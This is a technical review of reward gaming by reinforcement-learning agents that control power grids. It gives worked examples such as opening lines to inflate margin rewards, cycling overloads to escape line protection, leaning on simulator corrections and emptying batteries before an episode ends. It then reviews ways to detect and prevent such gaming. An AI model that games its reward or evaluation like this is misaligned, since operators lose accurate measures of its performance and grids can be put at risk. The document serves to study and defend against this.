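Suppose two identical parallel lines each carry 75 per cent of their limit. The margin reward gives each line 1 − ρ² up to its limit and 0 above it, where ρ is the line's load as a fraction of its limit, so the pair scores 0.875. If the agent opens one line, the other rises to 150 per cent and scores 0, but the open line carries nothing and scores 1, so the total rises to 1.0.

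Grid2Op's code for this reward doesn't prevent this, because it divides each line's flow from the power-flow solver by the line's limit without checking whether the line is connected. An open line should therefore show zero flow and earn the full score. The accompanying description gives a different formula, the sum of the squared margins, under which the total would rise even more, from 0.125 to 1.0.

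Under the formula in the code, opening one of two identical lines raises the score only if both are loaded above about 71 per cent. The simulator's line protection limits the gain further by disconnecting the remaining line on its third overloaded step, which ends the episode if the power has no other route. In that case, the agent gains 0.125 points in each of the first two steps and loses 0.875 in every later one, so keeping both lines closed gives the higher return for any discount factor above about 0.35.

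The trick can also make an existing overload worse. In the four-substation ring, opening the nearly idle line D–C raises the margin reward from 2.47 to 2.66, but it also raises the loading of line A–B from 110 to 120 per cent. Splitting substation B fixes the overload but scores only 2.10.

The agent can exploit this incentive longest when opening a line overloads no others. Suppose a 100 MW line carrying 90 MW runs beside a 1,000 MW line carrying 300 MW. If the agent opens the small line, the load on the large one rises from 30 to only 39 per cent of its capacity, and the agent can collect the higher score indefinitely. But the customers at the far end then depend on a single line.

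Designers have tried several patches. Grid2Op includes an alternative reward that averages the loading over connected lines only. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the reward of AlphaZero-2022 has a term for disconnected lines. Each one multiplies the reward by about 0.61, the same reduction as when the highest loading rises from 50 to 100 per cent. The table compares these rewards on the two pairs of lines:

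| Reward for one step | Equal lines, both closed | Equal lines, one open | Unequal lines, both closed | Unequal lines, small one open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, as coded | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.85 |
| Margin, as described | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| Connected lines only | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| AlphaZero-2022, before scaling | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Only the AlphaZero-2022 reward favours keeping the lines closed in both cases, and in the second case only because of its term for disconnected lines. Counting only connected lines isn't enough, because removing a heavily loaded line lowers the average loading. Dorfer and colleagues, who built AlphaZero-2022, describe its reward only as based on the summed loading of overloaded lines. They don't explain the disconnected-line term or mention an agent that opened lines to raise its score.

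RL2Grid uses a fixed penalty for each disconnected line. Marchesini and colleagues found that successful agents tended to have large line margins on a measure that also penalises disconnections, so these agents probably didn't get their margins by disconnecting lines. They didn't compare these agents with agents trained without the penalty.

The fixed penalty applies only in RL2Grid's unconstrained tasks. In the constrained tasks, the overload cost counts a line that the simulator disconnects, but not one that the agent opens. An overloaded line that trips and stays out for ten steps can add up to 10 to the cost, but if the agent opens it one step earlier, it adds nothing, even though the grid ends up in the same state. This is a hypothetical calculation, and opening the line may be sensible, since van der Sar and colleagues note that disconnection is often preferable to irreversible damage.

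Grid2Op also has a built-in reward that penalizes lines left disconnected. In its code, the penalty reaches its maximum at two lines, so leaving a third disconnected apparently doesn't increase it.

Many agents can't exploit open lines directly because they don't control line switches. In the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, most agents for the larger grids learn only to regroup substations, while hand-written rules switch the lines. A3C-2020 is an exception that trained on the margin reward with 295 line-switching actions available. Its overload penalty removes the incentive to open one of the equal lines, but not the incentive to open the small line in the unequal pair.

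An agent that can only regroup substations might still be able to idle a line by moving one end onto a busbar with nothing else attached. The line would then count as connected but carry no power. If the simulator allows this, the AlphaZero-2022 reward for the unequal pair would rise from 0.67 to 1.0. A more reliable fix would penalise the loss of redundancy itself, for example by checking what happens if the remaining line fails.

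### Repeated overloads, known attacks and knowledge of the future

Grid2Op's line protection counts only consecutive overloaded steps. In another purely arithmetic example, a line that runs at 130 per cent of its limit for two steps and at 95 per cent for the third never trips, however often the pattern repeats. Heating grows with the square of the current, so the line would receive on average 43 per cent more heat than at its limit, and a real line would overheat. An agent could produce this pattern by discharging a battery near the customers every third step.

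Marchesini and colleagues note that real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating, which the simulator's disconnection rule doesn't fully reflect. They suggest more realistic consequences for overloads, such as a system cost. They also note that operators can't connect every element to every busbar, so an agent may learn a split that the real substation doesn't allow.

Simulated attacks on lines leave another gap. Dorfer and colleagues report that the opponent in the 2022 competition grid disconnects lines at random times, but only from a predefined set. An agent could learn to protect the grid against those failures and neglect the rest. If the set contained 20 of the grid's 186 lines, an agent that survived every attack might still fail to keep the grid running when one of the other 166 failed. Marchesini and colleagues recommend testing every possible single failure, or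 training an adversary against the particular agent.

Some agents also use information in training that no operator has. The search that trained AlphaZero-2022 had access to the future of each scenario. Dorfer and colleagues tested a search with this access, and it kept the grid running for 76.9 per cent of all steps. A version of the agent without it, which simulated its 25 most promising actions and picked the best, reached 65.3 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the deeper search, so it's unclear how much comes from knowing the future. Dorfer and colleagues present the higher figure as a theoretical upper bound, so this isn't gaming. But reporting only such a figure would overstate how well the agent could run a real grid.

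### Free power from the neighbouring grid

A power-flow calculation needs at least one node that supplies any missing power and absorbs any surplus. In the environments built by Wolgast and Nieße, the connection to the external grid does this, so the agent doesn't have to balance production and demand.

Imports from the external grid are free in their economic dispatch task, and only a limit on the exchange keeps the agent from shutting down all its plants. The limit allows some export but no import. In the voltage control task, they limit the exchange of reactive power in both directions because the objective includes a cost for reactive power from the generators but not from the external grid.

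The limit only works if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. Suppose the city in the two-plant example could import power from a neighbouring grid for free, apart from a penalty on each megawatt. Each megawatt that replaces local generation saves €50 an hour. With a penalty of €40, the agent would import 50 MW instead of running the local plant and gain €500 an hour. With a penalty of €15, it would also shut down the remote plant and import all 150 MW, for a total penalty of €2,250 an hour, half the cost of the secure dispatch. The penalty therefore has to exceed the cost of the most expensive plant the agent needs to run.

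Wolgast and Nieße report the share of grid states in which an agent broke any limit, but not which limit it broke. Their agents may have relied on the external grid in some of the invalid states, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

Another solution is to charge the agent for the power it takes from outside. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent for a household with solar panels and a battery. The household buys missing power from the main grid and sells its surplus. Because the buying price is always higher than the selling price, the agent can't profit by buying and selling in the same hour. Prices suit a household, which is free to buy as much power as it likes, but a hard limit makes more sense for a grid that has to cover its own demand.

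### Orders that the simulator corrects

Simulators often correct impossible orders, such as charging a full battery, so that training can continue. A mistake in the correction can create energy from nothing. Suppose a household needs 4 kW more than its panels produce, and the agent orders all 4 kW from a battery that can deliver only 1 kW. If the simulator reduces the order to 1 kW, the household has to buy the other 3 kW. If it reduces only the battery's output and still calculates the purchase from the original order, the household gets the other 3 kW for free, and an agent would score best by relying on an empty battery.

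Salaorni and colleagues avoid this by correcting the action. They also deduct a penalty, weighted by λ, when an action needs correcting. To choose λ, they trained agents with eight values from 0 to 2 and compared them only on trading results and battery wear, so that the penalty didn't distort the comparison. The average result was best with λ = 0.1, so the penalty helped. Even with values far from 0.1, the agent did better than most of the fixed rules they tested, such as always sending half the surplus to the battery. They report no agent that exploited the correction.

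SafeOR-Gym, a benchmark suite by Ramanujam and colleagues, also combines corrections with penalties. In its unit commitment environment, the agent switches power plants on and off. The software automatically repairs orders that break a plant's ramping limits or minimum running time, but still adds the violation to the cost signal. In the storage environment, it cuts back any order for generation, battery use or load shedding that exceeds its limits, and penalises every excess. If a state value such as the battery's charge leaves its permitted range, the software moves it back and records the distance for a later penalty.

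Without such penalties, an agent can leave part of its job to the repair routine. For example, it could always order a plant to shut down an hour after starting it, and the routine would keep the plant running for as long as necessary. The results would look fine in the simulator, but on a real grid somebody would have to catch and replace each order. The same can happen in the unit commitment environment if the agent trains on the reward alone.

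The closest observed case is the 2022 L2RPN baseline, whose oversized orders may have come from training with automatic trimming. If so, the agent depended on a correction it didn't have later.

### Batteries emptied before the episode ends

Energy left in a battery at the end of an episode is worthless to the agent unless the reward gives it a value. Salaorni and colleagues' reward counts trading results and battery wear. RL2Grid's reward counts survival, line loading and operating costs. Neither includes a term for stored energy.

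Suppose a 100 MWh battery is full on the last evening of an episode. Power is worth €50 per megawatt-hour that evening and €80 the next morning. Emptying the battery in the evening earns €5,000. Waiting until the morning would earn €8,000, but the episode is over by then, so the agent sells in the evening. An operator who followed the same policy would miss out on €3,000.

An agent can wait until the end of an episode to empty its batteries only if it can tell that the end is near. RL2Grid's agents receive the current step as an input, and the SafeOR-Gym storage environment includes the time in its state, so agents in both could learn to do this.

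The effect matters most in short episodes. It might distort only the last day of a month-long episode, but with one-day episodes it would distort every day. It is probably negligible for Salaorni and colleagues, who compared their agents over a full year. Their household battery holds 21 kWh, worth about €5 at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. They don't report how much charge was left at the end of the year, so we don't know whether their agent emptied the battery.

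A designer can close the gap by paying the agent for leftover charge. In the example, the right price is €80 per megawatt-hour. At €120, the agent would buy power at €100 in the last hour just to fill the battery. Requiring the battery to end the episode at least as full as it started avoids choosing a price, but can force the agent to charge when power is expensive. If the episode ends only because of a time limit, the training code can instead keep using the estimated value of the next state, as described earlier for grids that survive to the end. If the agent has learned that estimate well, it includes what the stored energy will be worth later.

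### Alarms and the attention budget

The 2021 L2RPN competition asked agents to raise an alarm before they lost control of the grid, so that a human operator could step in. Without a limit on alarms, an agent could raise one at every step. It would then warn of every collapse, but the operator would learn nothing from the alarms. The competition therefore gave agents a limited attention budget, and each alarm used part of it.

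As an invented example, suppose the budget starts with three alarms and gains another every eight hours. Over a week, the agent can raise at most 24 alarms in 2,016 steps. If the score rewards only alarms raised in the hour before a collapse, an agent that raised one every eight hours would get credit for about one collapse in eight. The time window matters as much as the budget, because if the score accepted any earlier alarm, a single alarm at the start of the week would count for every later collapse.

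A reward for correct alarms can also make a collapse more attractive. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for finishing the week, 30 for a collapse it warned about and 0 for one it didn't. It has just used its last alarm, which covers only the next hour, and has a 25 per cent chance of finishing. Carrying on is worth 25 points on average, because any later collapse would come without a warning, while bringing down the grid within the hour is worth 30. The designer can remove this incentive by making the credit for a warned collapse small compared with the reward for finishing.

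### Simulator bugs

A bug can reward behaviour that no designer considered, so it is harder to anticipate than a flaw in a formula. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (2026) lists the bugs that the developers fixed in version 1.12.3, released in February 2026. In grids that started with some elements disconnected, the simulator couldn't determine which busbar to use if a command reconnected an element without specifying one. Another bug stored wrong settings for shunts, which supply or absorb reactive power.

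Either bug could have given an action a different effect in the simulator than on a real grid. The release notes don't describe an agent that exploited them, and most bugs probably make training harder rather than create an easy reward. An agent trained on an older version may still have adapted to the bugs, so it may not score as well on the corrected one.

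## How can gaming be detected, and which changes to the reward prevent it?

To detect gaming, a designer has to measure something the agent didn't train on, or change the test so that a trick stops working. The training return alone isn't enough, because an agent that games its reward also earns a high return.

### Scoring the agent on another measure

Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues checked their agents for "reward farming", their term for focusing so heavily on the training reward that an agent does badly on things the reward leaves out. They used a version of the L2RPN score, which is based on the cost of energy lost in the lines and of demand left unserved after a blackout. Their version prices unserved demand above the market rate. The do-nothing agent scores 0, and an agent that cuts the do-nothing agent's cost by 80 per cent scores 100, although the caption of the results plot gives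 20 per cent. The trained agents scored above 100 in many of the 20 scenarios, including the two they hadn't trained on, so the check found no reward farming.

But it could have caught only some kinds of gaming. Suppose the lines lose 2 per cent of the power that customers consume. If the do-nothing agent collapses the grid 14 hours before the end of the week, any agent that finishes the week saves at least 80 per cent, even if it never reduces losses. In most scenarios, a score of 100 therefore shows little more than that the agent survived. The training reward also depends on losses and survival, so the score mostly measures the same things.

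Neither the reward nor the score penalizes switching. The researchers had also lifted the simulator's limits on how many substations and lines an agent may change per step. An agent that rearranged the whole grid every 15 minutes could therefore have scored 100, although no operator would accept it. A cross-check is most useful when it measures something that operators care about and the reward omits.

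### Comparing with simpler controllers

A high score means more if a simpler controller can't match it. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) compares a learning agent with a rule-based one on the grid from the 2020 L2RPN competition. The rule-based agent simulates the available actions and picks a suitable one. The researchers raised its score by 27 per cent by having it favour actions that keep the grid stable even if one line fails, and by having it restore the original topology in quiet periods.

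Over 30 random seeds, the improved rule-based agent and the learning agent performed about equally well. The learning agent's main advantage was needing less computation. The comparison gives no sign that training on a reward led the agent away from the competition's objective, but it also suggests that training added little besides speed. The learning agent started by imitating the rule-based one, so some of its good behaviour may come from that imitation.

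Another useful baseline is a greedy controller, which simulates every candidate action one step ahead and picks the best. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) compares its agent with a greedy controller, a random agent and an ordinary PPO agent. If a greedy controller earned more reward per step than a trained agent but survived for less time, the reward would probably favour short-term gains over keeping the grid running.

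A do-nothing agent shows how hard the scenarios are. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026), it completed 152 of 764 scenarios on a 118-substation grid, while a controller that simulates actions and also optimises the dispatch completed 706. Without dispatch optimisation, that controller completed 682, failing 43 scenarios it had previously completed and completing 19 it had previously failed. A designer who changes a reward should also compare results scenario by scenario, because the total can improve even when the agent fails scenarios it used to complete.

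None of these baselines would reveal unnecessary curtailment. The low-voltage agent described earlier looked successful until Wolf and colleagues compared it with an optimiser that curtailed only as much as the limits required.

### Recording each kind of harm separately

The total reward can also hide how an agent behaves. An agent that survives 1,000 steps at 0.5 points each earns the same 500 points as one that survives 500 steps at 1 point each.

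*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports survival time, reward, overloads and voltage violations as separate measures. It also argues that a higher reward generally means more robust control, because an agent can accumulate less reward when an episode ends early. This argument holds only if ordinary steps earn positive rewards.

An agent's overload rate is the percentage of steps in which at least one line exceeds its limit. This rate must be read together with survival time. An agent that collapses the grid after 100 steps, two of them overloaded, has a rate of 2 per cent, while one that keeps the grid running for a week with 101 overloaded steps does a much better job but has a rate of 5 per cent.

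In RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues plotted line margins, overloads and distance from the original topology separately during training. The overload measure reflects both severity and duration. Successful agents tended to change the topology actively, so their success didn't come from doing nothing. Counting switching actions would also be useful, because an agent can alternate between two topologies at every step and still stay close to the original one.

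Recording why each episode ended also helps detect gaming. Of the 58 scenarios that the full rollout controller failed to complete, 51 ended because the power-flow software failed and 7 because something was infeasible, probably a dispatch order. If a trained agent mostly failed because of its own infeasible orders, a designer should check whether the reward favors ending the episode early.

### Changing the test

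*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) proposes changing the test in controlled ways. A real improvement should remain after the change. If the agent's score depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as a bug in the simulated physics, the agent may be gaming the evaluation.

The following tests apply this idea to the simulator gaps described earlier. They are suggestions, not published experiments:

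| Suspected trick | Change to the test | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying batteries before the episode ends | Run the grid for another day | Batteries are empty when the extra day begins |
| Opening lines to raise the margin reward | Rescore the run without counting open lines as spare capacity | Score falls much more than a rule-based agent's |
| Overloading a line for two steps out of three | Disconnect lines after one overloaded step | Lines that never tripped now trip regularly |
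| Relying on the simulator to trim orders | Reject infeasible orders | Many episodes end on infeasible orders |

Some of these changes also make the task harder for an agent that isn't gaming the reward. Stricter line protection, for example, should cause more blackouts under any controller. The designer therefore has to compare the agent's loss with that of a rule-based controller under the same change.

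A second test set-up can reveal programming errors as well as gaming. In local tests, the rollout controller kept updating its estimates of how power flows respond to changes. On the competition platform, the same code read these estimates from a copy of the grid that the platform never updated, so they stayed fixed at their values for the original topology. Local tests alone wouldn't have revealed this programming error.

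Automatic detectors are an alternative to designing a test for each trick. An earlier version of the stress-test paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), evaluated six on games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. One flags an episode when the ratio of training reward to true performance departs from its usual value. Another flags a sudden drop in the correlation between the two.

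Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found gaming in 21.3 per cent of them. Together, the detectors caught 81.7 per cent of the gaming, and 78.4 per cent of their alarms were correct. If only 2 per cent of a grid agent's episodes involved gaming, about four alarms in five would be false, assuming the detectors made errors at the same rates.

The detectors also need a well-defined true objective, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge. On a grid, a designer who could write the true objective as a formula would probably have used it as the reward. In practice, the detectors would compare the training reward with another proxy, such as the L2RPN score, and miss any trick that raises both.

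### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards for progress because a reward that depends only on survival gives an agent too little guidance, but an agent can game these added rewards. Suppose an agent on the four-substation ring earns 2 points whenever it relieves an overload. It could repeatedly split substation B and undo the split, collecting 2 points for each split.

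Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a potential φ(s), which is higher in better states, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Osei used potential-based reward shaping for a cleaning robot and cites a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that this kind of shaping never changes which policy is best.

For the ring, let φ be −10 times the highest line loading. The split lowers that loading from 1.1 to 0.9, so with γ = 0.99 the agent gains 0.99 × (−9) + 11 = 2.09 points. Undoing the split loses 1.89 points. After discounting, the two moves together earn 0.22 points, the same as the agent would get by leaving the overload alone for two steps, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

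The same cancellation happens over a whole episode of T steps. When the discounted terms are added up, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence the potential of the initial state, s₀, but it can influence how and when the episode ends. The potential must therefore be zero in every terminal state, because otherwise the shaping adds a terminal reward.

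This condition is easy to break on a power grid. Suppose φ is 10 times the average spare capacity of the lines, and the code also calculates φ after a blackout. Every line is then empty, so φ is 10. With γ = 0.99, an immediate collapse earns 9.9 points more than it would with a terminal potential of zero, which would nearly cancel the game-over penalty of −10 that some published agents use.

Setting the terminal potential to zero keeps the shaping from favouring either collapse or continued operation, though it can look wrong in the training logs. With the first potential, an agent that collapses the overloaded ring earns 11 points of shaping reward at once. If the ring could keep running at the same loading forever, the agent would earn 0.11 points at every step, which also adds up to 11 after discounting. At a time limit the grid is still running, so the code should use the next state's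 ordinary potential instead of zero, along with that state's estimated value.

Shaping can't fix a reward whose best policy is bad. In Osei's experiment, the agent that hid dirt under rugs had been trained with potential-based shaping. The shaping helped it reach the dirt, but the agent still scored as well by covering the dirt as by removing it.

### Putting limits before cost

Another remedy is strict priority, which ranks policies by their violations first and by cost only when their violations are equal. In the two-plant example, this selects the €4,500 dispatch at any penalty weight, because no saving can make up for an overload.

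The replacement and staged rewards described earlier are meant to achieve this with a single number, by scoring every valid state above every invalid one. This works when outcomes are certain but can fail when they are not, because the agent maximises its average score. Suppose that on the staged scale of Xiao and colleagues, one dispatch always respects the limits and scores 900, while another scores 1,000 but has a 1 per cent chance of losing stability and scoring −500 instead. The risky dispatch averages 985, so the agent chooses it.

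If software can check a rule in advance, the designer can remove the actions that break it, and the agent then needs no penalty to learn the rule. Anguiano-Batanero and colleagues use a mask that sets the probability of every illegal action to zero, for example when a line is under maintenance. Line limits are harder to enforce this way because finding out which actions would break them requires a power-flow calculation, and forecasts of wind and demand can be wrong.

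Strict priority also has undesirable consequences. If line limits rank above serving customers, an agent should cut off homes to avoid running a line at 101 per cent for five minutes. If the risk of a blackout ranks above cost, curtailing all wind power is justified even when it only lowers that risk from 10 to 9 in a million. Some risk always remains, so the agent would never consider cost. A tolerance solves this by letting the agent ignore differences below a certain level, but somebody has to choose that level.

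### Offering the operator several trade-offs

Multi-objective training leaves part of that choice until after training. The agent receives a separate reward for each goal, and training produces several policies with different trade-offs. An operator can then choose among the policies that no other policy beats on every goal.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) tested multi-objective training on a grid with five substations. The objectives were to reduce line loading, switching and distance from the original topology. When lines failed often, the resulting policies kept the grid running 24 per cent longer on average than policies trained on a single objective. With half the training steps, they lasted 22 per cent longer. The study leaves out redispatch and states that such a small grid doesn't reflect the complexity of a real one.

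In *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025) argue that training a policy for each trade-off takes too much computation on a real grid. Using data from the grid company TenneT, they trained a single agent with fixed weights to suggest a topology for each hour of the next day. A planning program then searched for the best plan for each number of topology changes from one to 24. It measured each plan by the highest line loading that would occur if any one element failed, and discarded plans that were worse than another plan on both loading and switching. This took four to seven minutes per day of operation.

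The grid had 1,659 substations, and the agents trained on 50 historical days. A day counted as solved if at least one plan kept the highest loading below the limit after a failure. The method solved all but one of the training days and all 31 test days from the same period. It solved more than 75 per cent of 181 later days, still better than a set of fixed topologies chosen by experts. The simulation used a simplified calculation that ignores voltages, so a plan could pass the test and still cause a voltage problem.

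With a list of plans, an operator can see the trade-off, for example that a third topology change would lower the highest loading from 97 to 92 per cent, and decide whether the change is worth making. With a single reward, that decision would be hidden in the reward's weights.

But the training weights still determine which options reach the list. One agent had a weight of 0.7 on how many of the following hours its topology would remain secure. It would tend to pass over a topology that was excellent for one hour and poor afterwards, so an operator who doesn't mind switching might miss an option they would want. The list also doesn't account for any goal the designer left out.

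The hypervolume, the usual measure of such a list, can also be misleading. El Manyari and colleagues use it to measure the area that the plans cover relative to a very bad reference plan with a loading of 3.1 and 25 changes. A plan with a loading of 0.98 and three changes scores 46.6. A plan with a loading of 1.05 and one change scores higher, at 49.2, although it leaves the grid insecure. They also report the number of solved days, which prevents this mistake.

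Outside power grids, Shihab and colleagues found that multi-objective rewards reduced gaming by 41.3 per cent and performance by 6.8 per cent. Constraints on behaviour reduced gaming by 28.1 per cent. Combining methods reduced gaming by 54.6 per cent and performance by 9.1 per cent. The researchers expect worse results in real use, where conditions change and agents may learn to avoid the detectors.

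### Letting the penalty weight adjust itself

Lagrangian methods don't require the designer to know the right penalty weight. The designer sets an allowed amount of violation, τ, and the algorithm maximises

L = J − λ(C − τ),

where J is the return, C is the expected total violation and λ is the penalty weight. After each round of training, it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(C − τ)).

The step size μ determines how fast the weight λ changes. λ rises while violations exceed the allowed amount and falls when they drop below it. As λ falls, the return has more influence on what the agent learns.

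Suppose the two-plant agent may overload its line by 5 MW on average, λ starts at 1 and μ is 0.5. While λ is below the shadow price of 30, the best policy overloads the line by 50 MW, so λ rises by 22.5 per update, to 23.5 and then 46. Once λ is above 30, the best policy stops overloading the line, and λ falls by 2.5 per update until it reaches 28.5. The policy then overloads the line again for one update, which raises λ to 51, and the cycle repeats.

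From then on, one update in ten produces a policy with a 50 MW overload, and the others produce policies with none. The overload averages 5 MW over the cycle, as required, but no single policy has a 5 MW overload. The policy the operator gets depends on when training stops. Smaller steps and slower learning can dampen the cycle, but a designer should still test the final policy instead of relying on the average over training.

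If the allowed amount τ is zero, the weight λ can rise but never fall, because violations C can't be negative and so C − τ is never below zero. If storms or random attacks make some violations unavoidable, λ grows without limit and has all the disadvantages of a very large penalty.

### Why constrained agents did worse in RL2Grid

Marchesini and colleagues used this method for the RL2Grid agents that adjusted their own penalty weights. One version limited overloads, and the other limited unserved demand and islands. The constrained agents did worse than ordinary PPO agents on both survival and overloads, and they often exceeded the allowed totals.

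The researchers' explanation is that the constraints made the task harder to learn. This is plausible, because an agent that can't keep the grid running will also fail to control the overloads. Early in training, almost every policy breaks the limits, so the penalty grows before the agent has learned any useful actions. But the researchers didn't test this, which they could have done by adding the constraints only after the agent had learned to run the grid.

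The conflicting thresholds mentioned earlier make the result harder to interpret. The supplement's allowed total of 50 for unserved demand and islands would have no effect, because the two together add at most 2 to the cost before the episode ends. The weight λ would then fall to zero, and training would be the same as ordinary PPO. It seems more likely that the supplement swapped the two thresholds and the 50 belongs to overloads. The allowed total for unserved demand would then be zero, as in the main text, and its weight could only rise under the plain update rule.

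The overload constraint can also encourage an agent to end the episode early, because it limits total overloads over the whole episode. Suppose an agent earns 0.05 points per step and overloads one line in every tenth step. Once λ exceeds 0.5, each further step lowers the agent's total on average, and a grid collapse stops the loss by ending the episode. λ will eventually reach that level if the agent can't meet the overload limit in any other way. This hypothetical example doesn't explain the RL2Grid result by itself, since collapsing early should have reduced total overloads. A designer can remove the incentive by limiting average overloads per step instead, or by adding a large enough terminal penalty.

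### A constraint against gaming in the cleaning gridworld

Osei tested a constraint directly against gaming, but in a toy task unrelated to power grids. The cleaning robot from earlier could hide dirt from its sensor by covering it with a rug, or by picking it up and never taking it to the bin. Osei gave each covered piece of dirt a cost of 1, and added another 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The training reward was the increase in the sensor's count plus the shaping term, minus 2 times the cost. The weight of 2 stayed fixed, so this was an ordinary penalty rather than a self-adjusting one.

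| Final policy | Sensor's count | Dirt delivered, out of 4 | Dirt covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The sensor gave both robots the same score, so only the separate count of deliveries showed the improvement. Covering raises the sensor's count by 1 but incurs a penalty of 2, so it lowers the total reward.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty, because the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the software gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the unpenalised agent. The demonstrations therefore seem to have been essential, and an agent trained with demonstrations but no penalty would have been a better comparison.

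Osei writes that the final policy neither covered nor abandoned dirt, but its recorded cost was 1. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still holding one piece. The penalty for this comes only at the end, and the discount factor was 0.95. If the robot picks up dirt 14 or more steps before the end, the discounted penalty is smaller than the 1 point it gains. Picking up dirt and keeping it then scores higher than leaving it on the floor, although delivering it scores higher still.

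The study also derives an exact relation for this task:

sensor's gain = dirt delivered + cost.

Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or added 1 to the cost. If the software kept the total cost of every episode at or below a cap K, the number of deliveries would therefore be at least the sensor's gain minus K. Osei hasn't yet trained an agent with such a cap. The figures reported for the unpenalised agent are also slightly inconsistent, because every layout starts with a count of 20 and this agent finished at 23, but Osei lists a gain of 2.

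### When the constraint measures the wrong thing

Osei's relation holds because the cost includes every way to fool the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt into a corner that the sensor can't detect, it could raise the sensor's count without adding to the cost. It could then satisfy the constraint perfectly without cleaning anything.

A constraint can be gamed in the same ways as a penalty because, for any given penalty weight λ, the agent is maximising a reward that includes a penalty. It gains from anything that lowers the measured violation, whether or not the real harm falls. Adjusting λ automatically can make the problem worse, because once the agent hides some of its violations, the constraint looks satisfied and λ falls, which weakens the penalty for the violations that are still measured.

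RL2Grid's overload constraint can be gamed because it ignores the size of an overload and any line that the agent opens itself. If 50 violations are allowed, an agent can run a line at 180 per cent of its limit as often as at 101 per cent, although the larger overload produces more than three times as much heat. To detect this, a designer could record the heat in each line without using it in training. If the measured violations fell while the heat stayed the same or rose, the agent would be satisfying the constraint without protecting the lines.
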